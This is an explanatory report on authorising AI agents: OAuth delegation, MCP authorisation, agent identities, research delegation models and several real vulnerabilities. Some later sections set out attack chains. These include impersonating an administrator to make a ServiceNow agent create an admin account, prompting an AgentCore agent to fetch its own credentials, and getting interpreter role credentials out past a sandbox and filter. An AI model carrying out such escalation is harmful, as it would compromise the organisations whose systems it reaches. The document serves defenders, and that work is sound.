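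The standard has two risks that a careless owner could miss. First, a single request for several scopes at several services asks for every scope at every service, so a request meant to cover reading at the logging service and restarting at the computing service asks for both rights at both services. Second, the exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if Ana's original token stops working, the new one normally remains valid until it expires.

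When agents act in a chain, the authorisation server can nest earlier actors inside the actor claim, so that the storage agent's token shows that the agent works for the operations agent, which works for Ana. But Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to decide on access using only the token's main claims and the current actor, so the earlier actors are useful only to investigators. To attenuate permissions, the authorisation server therefore has to narrow the scopes at every exchange. The standard allows this but leaves the policy to whoever runs the server.

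### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client inside the agent's application calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification's revision of July 2026, applies OAuth to that connection:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that identifies the server's authorisation server. It should also list the scopes that the request needs.
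2. The client looks up that authorisation server and identifies itself, preferably through a web address at which it publishes its details.
3. The client opens Ana's browser, where she logs in and approves the access. The client has to specify which MCP server the token is for.
4. The browser returns a one-time code. If the reply includes the name of its issuer, the client checks that it matches the authorisation server it chose. It then exchanges the code for an access token, using a secret it created earlier to prove that it started the process.
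5. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server must reject any token that the authorisation server issued for someone else.

The issuer check in step 4 is new in this revision. An agent may deal with many MCP servers, each with its own authorisation server, and without the check a malicious authorisation server could trick the client into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and stresses that all come from long-established OAuth practice.

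An MCP server often has to call another service to do its work. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to forward the client's token and requires a separate one, issued by the other service's authorisation server. This prevents a token for the log tool from working at the database behind it, but does not determine whose permissions the separate token carries. If the MCP server obtains the token on Ana's behalf, her limits still apply. If it uses a standing token of its own, the database can identify only the MCP server. The server could then become a confused deputy, using its own access to do something Ana isn't allowed to do, so it must check her rights itself.

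The specification also lets a client's access grow. When a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses and lists what is missing. A client working for a user should then ask for a new token that covers both its earlier scopes and the new ones. An agent can therefore start with fewer permissions than a broad grant would give it and ask for more as it discovers what it needs. Over a long task, though, the token's scopes accumulate. Each new request goes back to the authorisation server, where the user or a policy can refuse it. If the user decides, the protection depends on how carefully they read each request, even after they have seen several others.

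Authorisation is optional in MCP. The flow above is for connections over the web, while servers that run on the user's machine should take credentials from their environment. On Ana's laptop, those credentials may well be hers, in which case the tool acts under her identity.

### Cross-application access grants

An employer may want to decide which tools an agent can reach instead of leaving that choice to each employee, and it can do so at its identity provider. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines a short-lived signed grant for this purpose. The May 2026 version is still a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force and may change.

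Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* applies the grant to agents. Ana logs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, and the application receives a token proving that she did. The application sends this token to the identity provider and asks for access to, say, the ticketing system. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as which groups Ana belongs to, and returns a grant that names Ana, the application and the ticketing system's authorisation server. The application presents the grant to that server, which applies its own policy and issues an access token without showing Ana a consent screen. According to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), the MCP extension became stable in June 2026, and Okta was the first identity provider to support it.

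Two organisations must therefore approve the request before the agent can act, but their checks take little account of the task. If the policy lets Ana's application edit tickets, the agent can edit them whether she asked for a summary or a clean-up, unless the application requests a narrower scope.

The draft by Parecki and colleagues forbids an application from reusing a grant at another service. Each additional step needs a new grant or some other mechanism, which gives the company another chance to narrow the agent's authority. But the draft doesn't settle how to identify the agent. An application may send a token that identifies an actor, but the draft doesn't define how to process it. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could pair a genuine user token with an unrelated actor token and so overstate the actor's authority. They add that the application's identity can't substitute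 for the agent's. If ten agents run inside one application, the grant may not distinguish them.

The April 2026 draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the acting agent across several kinds of token. It leaves each organisation to decide whether a given agent may act for a given user, so even if everyone adopts it, the company will still have to write the rule that the operations agent may work for Ana.

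### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra and Google Cloud

A token can name the agent only if the agent has an identity. Microsoft and Google both introduced identities designed for agents in 2025. The products have been changing quickly, so this account describes them as of late 2025.

In Microsoft Entra, an administrator or developer first creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. The blueprint holds the credentials, and the agent identities made from it have none. The service that runs an agent authenticates as the blueprint and then obtains a token for the particular agent. The company therefore doesn't have to manage a password for every agent, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials can obtain tokens for all the agents made from it.

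An Entra agent can act for a logged-in user, under its own permissions, or through a paired user account for systems that need one, such as a mailbox. When it acts for a user, Microsoft automatically computes part of the intersection, so the agent can do only what both the user's rights and its delegated permission allow. This restricts the agent less when a service's permissions are broad. For managing Azure resources, Microsoft offered a single delegated permission that covers everything the user can do there. The intersection would therefore include all of Ana's Azure rights, and an operations agent would need other limits.

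Google gives each agent deployed on Agent Engine its own principal if the owner turns the feature on. Otherwise several agents may share a service identity, and a permission the owner grants for one applies to all of them. Google also ties an agent's tokens to a certificate that its runtime holds, so a thief who copies a token can't use it from another machine, but could still misuse it by controlling the agent. To act for a particular user, the agent needs that user's consent and a separate token.

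### Research designs for delegation

South and colleagues (2025) proposed authenticated delegation, an extension of OAuth that gives the agent its own token and adds a delegation token linking the agent to the user. Ibrahim and Li think its main attraction is that companies can keep their existing identity systems. South and colleagues also favour limiting which resources an agent can reach over listing every action it may take. A company already knows where its payroll files are, but it can't foresee every way an agent might combine actions.

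Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, while the conditions that justified it can change. Their June 2026 framework stores delegations in a graph and checks it at every request. An agent may read a document only if a chain of delegations leads back to a user who may read it, the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the document belongs to, and the document lies within what the user delegated. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has a session in the engineering area and can open an engineering folder because Bob can. When the hour ends or the session leaves that area, the agent loses access, and nobody has to revoke a token.

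They distinguish six types of delegation. A full delegation lets the agent do whatever the user can. A scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, a conditional one holds only in stated circumstances, and a temporal one expires. A depth-bounded delegation limits how many times agents may pass it on. With a bound of zero, the operations agent could not pass it to the storage agent. A group delegation needs several people's approval, which would suit deleting storage.

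The rules Ibrahim and Li publish have a gap when several users share an agent. They require that some authorised user has delegated to the agent and that the agent has a session in the right area, but the session records only the agent, not the user it is serving. Suppose Ana and Ben both delegate to the operations agent and only Ana may read a folder. Read literally, the rules would let the agent open the folder during Ben's session, because Ana's delegation satisfies them. Tying each session to one user, or giving each user a separate agent identity, would close the gap. Ibrahim and Li provide proofs and speed tests on synthetic data, but they have not tested their framework on the complex permissions of a working company.

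SAGA, which Zhou and Zhang include in their survey, separates permission to contact another agent from permission for the requests that follow. A central provider first checks whether the agent's owner allows this caller to make contact. If so, the agent being contacted issues a token that limits how long the caller may send requests and how many it may send. The operations agent could then be allowed to contact the storage agent but be cut off after ten requests. Limiting the number of requests does little to control their content, and a single request can delete a disk, so the storage agent also has to calculate effective authority.

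Other designs use tokens that a holder can narrow and nobody can widen. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which builds on macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers published in 2014. The service that issues a macaroon has a secret key k and computes a signature from the token's identifier. Each added restriction produces a new signature, using the previous one as the key:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

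sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The operations agent might hold s₁, with the restriction "checkout service only". It can add "read only", compute s₂ and pass s₂ to the storage agent. The storage agent can add further restrictions but can't remove "read only", because it would need s₁. The service, which has k, recomputes the whole sequence and rejects the token if a restriction has been removed.

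A macaroon enforces attenuation, meaning that permissions can only narrow as agents pass them on, without relying on those agents to calculate the narrower permissions or requiring them to contact the issuer at each step. It doesn't show whether the first token was too broad. CAPMAS and a related design by El Helou and colleagues choose the scopes by how well their meaning matches the task, so a model may be making that choice. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the mathematical guarantee that a later agent can't expand the permissions from the initial selection of those permissions, which can still be wrong.

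### Is the agent a principal or an extension of its user?

The choice of mechanism reflects a disagreement about what an agent is. In one view, it is an extension of its user, like an email program, and should have the user's permissions. The rules that already apply to the user then apply to anything they run, and the company has no new identities to manage. In the other view, the agent is a principal in its own right, which the company can restrict, monitor and switch off without changing the user's account.

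*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the extension view. Companies can trust their staff with broad permissions because professional judgement, supervision and the fear of losing a job restrain how people use them. An employee may be able and allowed to do something and still hold back because it would be wrong in the circumstances. When the company let Ana restart any service, it was relying partly on her to know when not to. An agent with the same permission lacks that safeguard and has no career to protect.

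But treating the agent as fully independent brings back the problem of Ben's restart. Ibrahim and Li therefore give agents distinct identities and forbid them to act without a user's delegation. Surapani and colleagues also reject both extremes. They let the organisation that deploys the agent set limits too, since it may prohibit something the user could otherwise request. They also want each important action to be traceable to a person who can contest it afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably achieve this from end to end.

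The two views conflict less once the company separates identity from authority. The agent needs its own identity so that the company can distinguish its actions from Ana's in the log and disable the agent alone, but having an identity need not give it authority to act. When a person requests work, the company can limit the agent to actions that both its own permissions and that person's permissions allow.

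Tabata holds that established OAuth practice extends to agents, while Ibrahim and Li consider it poorly suited to long chains of delegation and changing conditions. When Ana uses one agent to reach one logging service, token exchange already gives the service the scope and the two names it needs, hers and the agent's. Ibrahim and Li's objection is stronger when agents call other agents, because RFC 8693 requires services to disregard every actor but the latest.

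### Too little authority, or no user at all

A strict intersection can block work that the company wants done. Ben may need last month's total sales, which sit in a database he can't read because it also contains customers' addresses. The agent has permission to read the database, but the intersection removes that permission when the agent acts for Ben. Giving Ben read access would let him see everything else in the database, including the addresses.

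Payroll programs solve this by lending authority for one fixed purpose, and a company can do the same for an agent by building a tool that returns only monthly totals. The tool reads the database under its own identity, and Ben gets permission to use the tool. "Read monthly sales totals" is then in Priv(U) and remains in the intersection. However, someone must build and check each tool, and an agent limited to prepared tools is less useful for unexpected questions. For a rare action such as a restart, Ben could ask and Ana could approve, which would make the action hers as well as his.

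Scheduled agents pose a harder problem because there is no user to fill in for U in the formula. For example, the operations agent might check the disks every night. If the company treats the missing user as someone with no permissions, the intersection is empty and the agent can't read a single metric. If the company leaves Priv(U) out, the agent gets every permission that is in both its role and the task's grant, and a careless grant could let it delete storage while nobody is watching.

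One option is to use the authority of whoever set up the schedule. Jones and colleagues allow the authorisation server to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens, for use when the user is absent. MCP clients may also request refresh tokens, though the server can decline. Ana's limits then apply to the nightly job, but the job also depends on her employment. When she changes teams, it either stops without warning or, if nobody updates her permissions, keeps running with rights she should no longer have.

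The company could instead give the nightly job its own identity with only the two permissions it needs, reading logs and metrics. Security then depends on who can edit the job, because it runs without the user check that a live request would get. A separate identity is safer than the operations agent's usual role, which has to be broad enough for Ana's repairs. But it conflicts with Ibrahim and Li's rule that agents act only under a user's delegation, unless the company records a responsible person as the delegator.

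Advance approval can also become outdated. Shajari proposes that a principal set a ceiling on an agent's authority and that the system calculate a narrower effective authority beneath it, updating it as conditions change. Each change gives the effective authority a new version number. For example, a trading agent might queue an order under version 41. If the market then becomes unstable and the system lowers the agent's trading limit, the version becomes 42, and the enforcement point rejects the old order before it reaches the broker. Shajari tested this in a single field with a simulated broker. The test shows that the mechanism can work in software, but it provides little evidence of how well a company could define the conditions.

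The nightly job could use the same check. If Ana approves a restart at six in the evening and another engineer begins a repair at nine, the agent should need fresh approval at midnight, even though neither Ana's permissions nor its own have changed.

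## What happens when an agent's endpoint fails to check its callers?

An agent can stay within its caller's limits only if the runtime verifies who the caller is and checks whether they may use that agent. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Microsoft and ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments, fixed three flaws in which a service failed to perform one of these checks.

### Three checks on a credential

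An endpoint that receives a credential has to answer three questions:

1. **Is it genuine?** The endpoint verifies that a trusted issuer signed the token and that it hasn't expired. Without this check, a caller can invent a token or send none.
2. **Is it meant for this service?** Ana's token for the canteen's booking system is genuine, but it shouldn't work at the operations agent. Without this check, whoever runs the booking system could use her token to call the agent.
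3. **Does this caller have a right to this particular agent?** The endpoint looks up who owns the agent and whom the owner has admitted. Without this check, anyone who can use the service can reach every agent on it.

Developers can leave the first two checks to a standard software library, which needs only a few settings. They have to write their own check for whether an agent's owner has admitted the caller, because a standard library doesn't have that information. They can easily overlook a missing check, since a developer who tests the service with her own account and her own agent gets the right result with or without it. The mistake appears only when someone tries to use another person's agent.

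A service with many customers is especially exposed, because its customers often all log in through the same identity provider. An employee of one customer can then obtain a genuine token for the service, and only a check on whether the caller may use a particular agent stops that employee from invoking a rival firm's agent.

Microsoft has fixed two such failures. PolicyLayer's *Azure MCP Server Missing Authentication* describes a Microsoft tool server that disclosed information because it did not authenticate its callers. ZeroPath, a security company, describes a flaw made public in May 2026 in agents that customers had published from Azure AI Foundry to Microsoft 365. The service enforced authorisation too weakly, so an attacker could gain privileges without logging in.

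### Watching the Azure SRE Agent

siddhigupta (2026), in *From Toil to Trust*, explains the appeal of Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's fault-finding product: outages now tend to come from dependencies across computing, networking and storage, and the agent helps staff to diagnose them. To do that, it has to read from many systems, and its users want to follow what it finds.

Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave discovered the flaw in Azure SRE Agent, according to Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026). The flaw was in a hub that uses SignalR, a Microsoft technology that lets a server send live updates to connected programs. The hub required an Entra token and checked that it was genuine and meant for the service, but did not check whether the caller had any right to access the agent. Someone with an account in an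 unrelated organisation could therefore connect to another company's agent and watch it work, including its exchanges with users.

Suppose Ana's company used this product and she asked the agent why the checkout page was slow. An outsider could have watched her question and the agent's work on it. Even a harmless investigation would have revealed which services the company runs and which of them was failing. If the agent had printed a database password, the outsider would have seen it.

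The flaw let an outsider read the agent's activity, but not use the hub to order the agent to restart a service or delete a disk. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws (CVE-2026-32173), shows that Microsoft rated the effect on confidentiality as high and the effects on integrity and availability as none. A stolen password might still let the outsider do those things by another route, with whatever permissions the password carried.

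Microsoft scored the flaw at 8.6 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-32173*. The two assessments differ in a single input, called scope, which records whether the damage reaches beyond the component that has the flaw. If it doesn't, the score is the sum of two subscores, one for impact and one for how easy the flaw is to exploit. If it does, the formula raises the impact slightly and multiplies the sum by 1.08. In both cases the result is rounded up to one decimal place:

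Scope unchanged: 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which gives 7.5

Scope changed: 1.08 × (3.99 + 3.89) = 8.51, which gives 8.6

Microsoft's choice makes sense for an agent because the hub carries information the agent has collected from other systems. If the flaw had also let outsiders fully control the agent, its score under the same formula would have been 10.0.

Microsoft filed the flaw under "improper authentication", but the hub did authenticate its callers. It did not check what they were authorised to access. The copy at cve.yack.one also lists "incorrect authorization", which fits better. The label matters when choosing a remedy. A stronger login would not have helped, because the watcher had already logged in properly as an employee of another organisation.

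Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 10 March 2026 and published the entry on 2 April, after fixing the flaw. Customers had nothing to install because only Microsoft runs the service. The next day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no known exploitation. This is weak reassurance, because someone who only listens sends the agent no instructions and so would leave nothing unusual in the agent's conversations or on the customer's servers. The best evidence would be the hub's record of who connected, if Microsoft kept one.

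### The August 2026 flaw

Four months later, Microsoft fixed a more serious flaw in the same product. Microsoft's entire description of it, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) reproduces it, is that "missing authorization" allows "an authorized attacker to elevate privileges over a network". The *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats that sentence and adds no detail about how the flaw worked.

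The flaw's score is 9.9. An attacker needs only low privileges and no help from another person. Microsoft rates the possible effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability all as high, so this flaw could have let an attacker change or disrupt things, whereas the April flaw only let outsiders read them.

An "authorized attacker" is someone who already has some legitimate access. Microsoft hasn't explained what that access was. It might have been a role on the victim's own agent, in which case someone like Ben, whom the company allowed to ask for a restart, might also have been able to approve it. Or an account with another customer might have been enough, as in April, and every company using the product would have been exposed to every other. These possibilities call for different reviews of past activity, and customers can't tell from the published description which one to carry out.

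Arghire reports in *Microsoft, Apple Release Fresh Security Updates* that Microsoft addressed the flaw on 6 August. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for August 2026* (2026) lists it among those that Microsoft considers less likely to be exploited. A lower likelihood of exploitation doesn't reduce the damage a successful attack could do. Customers can still assess what was at stake by checking which permissions their agents held before 6 August.

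### ServiceNow and the borrowed administrator

ServiceNow's customers use its software to handle support tickets, staff requests and the records behind them. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what a user wants, such as a password reset, and then follows fixed steps that a developer wrote for that request. It can also receive messages from outside programs such as Slack, so employees don't have to open ServiceNow. When ServiceNow added AI agents that other companies' agents could contact, it connected its new agents to the same entry point that Virtual Agent used for outside messages.

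In AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, Aaron Costello, who found the flaw, explains how an outsider could combine three weaknesses to become an administrator through that entry point.

The first was a shared secret. An outside program identified itself with a fixed credential, much like a password, and ServiceNow had shipped the same one to every customer. Anyone who learned it could contact the system of any customer that had the feature switched on. Because the credential wasn't tied to one customer, having it didn't prove that the sender was authorized to use that customer's system. On its own, it gave the sender little access, because ServiceNow still treated them as an unknown outsider.

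Then the sender had to say which employee they were. ServiceNow accepted an email address as proof and linked the conversation to that employee's account without asking for a password or a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The messages never went through the company's normal login page, so any protections there did not apply. Email addresses are also easy to find or guess.

The last weakness was an agent that ServiceNow installed by default along with its AI application. It could create records in any table of the customer's database, including the tables that hold user accounts and their roles. It also had the same identifier at every customer, so an attacker didn't need inside knowledge to find it. Costello discovered that someone could run an agent this way even if its owner hadn't made it available in a chat channel. The agent only had to be active, and the user had to have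 the necessary permissions, which an outsider posing as an administrator would have.

Each of these weaknesses would have been much less useful alone. An outsider with only the secret had no employee's identity to use. The email rule was useless without the secret, because the system would have rejected the outsider's messages. The more conventional way to reach the agent required a ServiceNow account. Together, the weaknesses let an outsider pose as an administrator, have the agent create a new account, and give that account full administrative rights. Costello then logged in with the new account in his test.

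The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record, but this didn't stop him. Although ServiceNow sent the question to an address he couldn't read, he could predict the question and send an approval anyway. The system accepted the approval because it appeared to come from the same administrator as the request. A human approval step helps only if the approver proves their identity in a way the requester can't imitate. If Ben can write to the operations agent as Ana, he can approve his own restart request.

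AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow changed the credentials and removed the agent, and by 30 October it had fixed most of the systems it hosts, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. The fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of the AI agents application, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent interface. ServiceNow told CyberScoop it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. CISA also recorded no exploitation in a note of 14 January 2026 attached to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026).

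These fixes broke the specific chain Costello built. AppOmni warns that customers can recreate it, because they can build equally powerful agents and write their own rules for linking accounts. It recommends requiring a second factor when someone links an outside identity to an employee's account. This requires both changing the setting and having the script that links the accounts carry out the check. AppOmni also advises reviewing new agents before they go live and switching off agents that nobody uses.

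AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents, so it has an interest in describing the flaw that way. ServiceNow itself rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3, but that doesn't show it was the worst of its kind. It is harder to judge how many companies were vulnerable. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) says that 85% of Fortune 500 companies use ServiceNow, but only those with the affected applications were vulnerable. AppOmni says that nearly half of its own Fortune 100 customers use those applications.

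| | Azure SRE Agent, April 2026 | Azure SRE Agent, August 2026 | ServiceNow, fixed October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed | An account in any organisation | Some low-level access | The shared secret and an employee's email address |
| What failed | Check on the caller's right to the agent | Authorisation; details unpublished | Proof of who was calling |
| What it allowed | Watching | Gaining privileges; details unpublished | Acting as any user, and running an agent as that user |
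| Vendor's score | 8.6 | 9.9 | 9.3 (newer scoring version) |
| Vendor's label | Improper authentication | Missing authorisation | Execution with unnecessary privileges |

The labels are a poor guide to what went wrong. ServiceNow's label identifies the powerful agent but omits the impersonation that let outsiders use it. A search of the CVE list for authentication failures would miss the ServiceNow flaw, where authentication did fail, and return the April flaw even though authentication worked there.

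### Reachable and exploitable

When a provider hosts the agents, a missing check in its code can affect every customer at once, and a single repair can reach them all too. CISA marked both the April flaw and ServiceNow's as automatable, which means an attacker could write a program to repeat the attack against many targets. ServiceNow fixed its flaw on most of its hosted systems a week after AppOmni's report.

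A company that runs its own agent runtime or tool server has to get all three checks right itself. It may start the software on a laptop, where only one person can reach it, and later move it to a server with a public address without adding a login. Researchers look for such servers by sending ordinary requests to large numbers of internet addresses and recognising the software from its replies.

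The count from such a scan can overstate how many servers are open to misuse. A server that replies may still refuse anyone without a token. One that lists its tools to a stranger has skipped authentication at least for that request, but it may check credentials before running a tool. A tool that does run may be harmless, such as one that only reports the weather. A server that looks valuable may also be a decoy that security teams set up to study attackers.

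A researcher would have to run a server's tool and see what it could reach to establish that the server is exploitable. That means using someone else's system without permission, so a careful researcher stops earlier. A count of reachable servers is therefore usually an upper limit on how many of the servers found are open to abuse. It can also miss servers, such as those on private networks that any employee or infected laptop could call. A scan that runs for months may also count the same machine several times as its address changes.

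An owner doesn't face this restriction and can test its own server fully. The owner can call it with no credential, with a genuine token for another service, and with a valid token for a person who should have no access. The server should refuse all three requests. The third request would have exposed the April flaw if the tester had used an account from outside the company.

### Do agents make ordinary flaws worse?

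Shared passwords and missing access checks are much older than AI agents. Costello argues that agents "significantly amplify" the damage such flaws can do, and Willing (2026) repeats this claim in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*. One way to test the claim is to remove the agent but keep the flaw, and see what an attacker could still do.

Costello compares the risk in ServiceNow with and without the agent. He calls the risk from the shared secret and the email rule alone "relatively minimal". An outsider could have messaged the support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps asking them to create an account, but could not have read their reply. With the agent, the outsider could create the account directly. His estimate may be too low for some customers, since a fixed workflow can also do something important, such as ordering equipment.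 Even so, a misleading message is much less serious than full control of the system.

It isn't clear how much of that difference comes from AI. The agent was dangerous because it had a tool that could write to any table, and a conventional program with the same tool behind the same entry point would have been too. But a developer who writes a fixed workflow decides in advance which records it may create. This agent accepted a goal in plain language and worked out the steps, so Costello could have it create a new account with an administrator's role even though nobody had built a workflow for that.

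The closest comparison to the Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors a company's identity systems without an AI agent. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) describes a flaw that Microsoft introduced in the service on 23 July 2026 and did not detect until 9 November. Attackers used it to read technical contacts' email addresses and details such as the organisation's name, its licence level and the time its directory last synchronised. They got no passwords or tokens, and Microsoft found no sign that they had changed anything.

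This information is useful for writing a convincing fraudulent email, but it is much less than a live view of an engineer's investigation. The service without an agent could return only a fixed set of fields, while what an agent reveals depends on what its users ask and what it reads to answer them. The comparison isn't exact, because the two services had different flaws. Attackers are known to have used the flaw in the service without an agent, but nobody has reported an attack through any of the three agent flaws.

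Other services without agents have exposed more. Okaz's *ثغرة «مايكروسوفت» تهدد شركات الطاقة* reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Azure API Management, which companies use to control access to their APIs, and obtained access keys stored there. Norwegian authorities linked the flaw to attacks on energy companies. Each key's permissions limited what the attackers could do next, just as a hijacked agent's role limits the damage it can do.

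Severity scores don't distinguish agents from other services either. In the August release where the Azure SRE Agent flaw scored 9.9, Cisco Talos lists three flaws with the maximum score of 10.0: missing authorisation in Microsoft Teams, missing authentication in Planetary Computer Pro, and improper authentication in Azure SQL Database. The agent's flaw would also have scored 10.0 if an attacker had needed no privileges, so the 0.1 difference doesn't mean the agent was safer. The scale also stops at 10, so it can't show whether one complete takeover would spread further than another.

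The evidence supports a narrower claim than Costello's, which is that a missing check exposes whatever the agent has permission to do. Companies tend to grant agents broad permissions because they can't predict what an agent will need. A stranger who got past the operations agent's endpoint could try to use all six of its permissions, but only two if the company had limited its execution role to reading logs and metrics.

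## How can someone with few permissions gain an agent's permissions?

The wrong person can use an execution role even when every check at the endpoint works. Suppose the company lets Ben invoke an agent whose role has more permissions than he does. He can then try to use those permissions through the agent. Security engineers call it privilege escalation when someone uses the permissions they have to gain others that nobody meant to give them.

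### Counting the roles a caller can reach

To see who could gain what, the company can draw an arrow from a caller to an execution role whenever the caller may invoke the agent that uses that role. Agents can invoke other agents, so arrows also lead from one role to another. A caller's reach is every role that a chain of arrows leads to:

Reach(c) = {r : a chain of arrows leads from c to r}

The company can work this out by listing the roles that c reaches directly, adding every role those roles can reach, and repeating until the list stops growing.

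Suppose the company now runs five agents, each with its own role. A help agent answers questions from the staff handbook, a report agent reads sales figures, and a payroll agent can change salaries. The other two are the operations agent and the storage agent. Ben may invoke only the help agent, and Ana only the operations agent. The company also allows the help agent to invoke the report agent and the operations agent to invoke the storage agent, so Ben and Ana can each reach two roles.

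A developer then replaces the two narrow rights with a rule that lets every agent invoke every other. The five agents now have 5 × 4 = 20 rights to invoke one another, and Ben and Ana can each reach all five roles, including payroll.

| Rights between agents | Arrows between agents | Roles Ben reaches | Roles Ana reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help → report, operations → storage | 2 | 2: help, report | 2: operations, storage |
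| The same, plus report → operations | 3 | 4: all but payroll | 2: operations, storage |
| Every agent may invoke every other | 20 | 5 | 5 |

A single extra arrow can give someone access to many more permissions. For example, someone might let the report agent invoke the operations agent so that sales reports can mention outages. This joins the two chains, so Ben can now reach the roles of both the operations agent and the storage agent. A reviewer who read only Ben's own permissions would see no change.

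With n agents, the broad rule creates n(n − 1) arrows. A sixth agent adds ten, and Ben can reach its role as soon as the company deploys the agent.

When callers can only send requests, reach is an upper limit on what they can get done, because an agent may refuse. For Ben to delete a disk through the storage agent, the help, report and operations agents must each pass his request on, and the storage agent must carry it out. If each agent complied with an improper request one time in ten, independently of the others, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. Ben's overall chance could be higher, because real agents may share a model and therefore a weakness, and he can rephrase his request as often as he likes. The example also assumes that each agent acts under its own role. If every agent limited itself to what Ben may do, he would gain no permissions through the chain.

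### Asking an agent and running code beside it

An ordinary invocation only lets Ben ask the agent to perform an action. The model may refuse, or the agent may not have a tool for it. If the request succeeds, Ben gets only the action he asked for.

He gains much more if he can run his own code in the agent's virtual machine. That code can send him the temporary credentials for the agent's role, which he can use from his own computer. Until they expire, he has every permission in the role, and his requests don't go through a model that might refuse them. He can also invoke any agent that the role may invoke. With the help agent's credentials, for example, he can invoke the report agent directly instead of persuading the help agent to do it.

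A company that maps its agents should therefore mark which arrows let the caller run code, and assume that those callers hold the agent's role.

Sometimes a caller can get an agent's credentials with a single prompt. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs could do this with an AgentCore agent. AgentCore used an old version of the metadata service, the local service that supplies credentials to programs in the virtual machine. That version answered any simple request, so a caller could prompt an agent that fetched web addresses to fetch its own credentials. Zenity told AWS in December 2025, and by February 2026 AgentCore used only the newer version, which requires a program to get a token first. A simple page-fetching tool generally can't do that, but a program that Ben writes can, so the change doesn't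 protect a role from callers who can run code.

### Code interpreters

An agent can total a spreadsheet more reliably by writing a short program than by guessing the sum. AgentCore's code interpreter is a separate virtual machine where the agent can run such programs. The standard interpreter has no credentials, but customers can create custom interpreters with an execution role, for instance to let programs read files from storage.

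Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, from 2025, points out that an interpreter accepts code from anyone who has permission to start a session and permission to submit code, including people and programs that have nothing to do with the agent. The caller gains everything the interpreter's role permits, so Sonrai concludes that anyone who can invoke a custom interpreter can effectively assume its role.

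Customers had few ways to prevent this. AgentCore did not yet support resource-based policies, so the owner of an interpreter couldn't list its permitted callers in one place. The only central control was an organisation-wide rule, which developers who create interpreters usually have no authority to write. Kamino found that the resource-based policies AWS added in December 2025 covered runtimes and gateways but not interpreters.

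AWS also offered a sandbox mode, which its documentation described as "complete isolation with no external network access". Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that a sandboxed interpreter could still read files from storage through AWS's ordinary interface, so the role's credentials had to be available inside it. The sandbox stopped code from contacting most other AWS services, but a caller could take the credentials out and use them elsewhere. In one demonstration, AWS refused to let an identity list the account's virtual machines, then allowed it once the identity had switched to the interpreter's credentials. A filter rejected code containing certain text associated with the metadata service, but Sonrai got round it easily.

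AWS replied that access to the credentials was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for configuring their roles. In response, it did publish a new documentation page that advises customers to give an execution role no more privileges than its callers have.

### The command permission

AWS introduced the command permission in March 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports shell command execution* (2026) explains that developers previously wrote their own code to run commands alongside an agent. AWS's *Execute shell commands in AgentCore Runtime sessions* adds that commands share the agent's files and environment, so a test can check a fix that the agent has just written.

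BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* shows that a caller with only this permission can obtain the credentials of the role behind a runtime or a managed harness. The command bypasses any safety filters the owner placed around the model. It also runs as root, the user with full control of the machine, even if the owner configured the agent to run as a less powerful user.

AWS's pages differ on whether running a command also requires permission for ordinary invocation. In BeyondTrust's test, the permission to run commands was enough by itself, so a policy that denies only ordinary invocation probably does not block commands.

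These calls don't always work. The caller has to know the agent's identifier, though anyone who may list the account's agents can look it up. Runtimes that accept access tokens reject these calls. Agents deployed before 17 March 2026 don't accept commands until the customer redeploys them. However, any policy that allows all AgentCore actions includes the command permission, so an administrator may have given it to Ben without meaning to.

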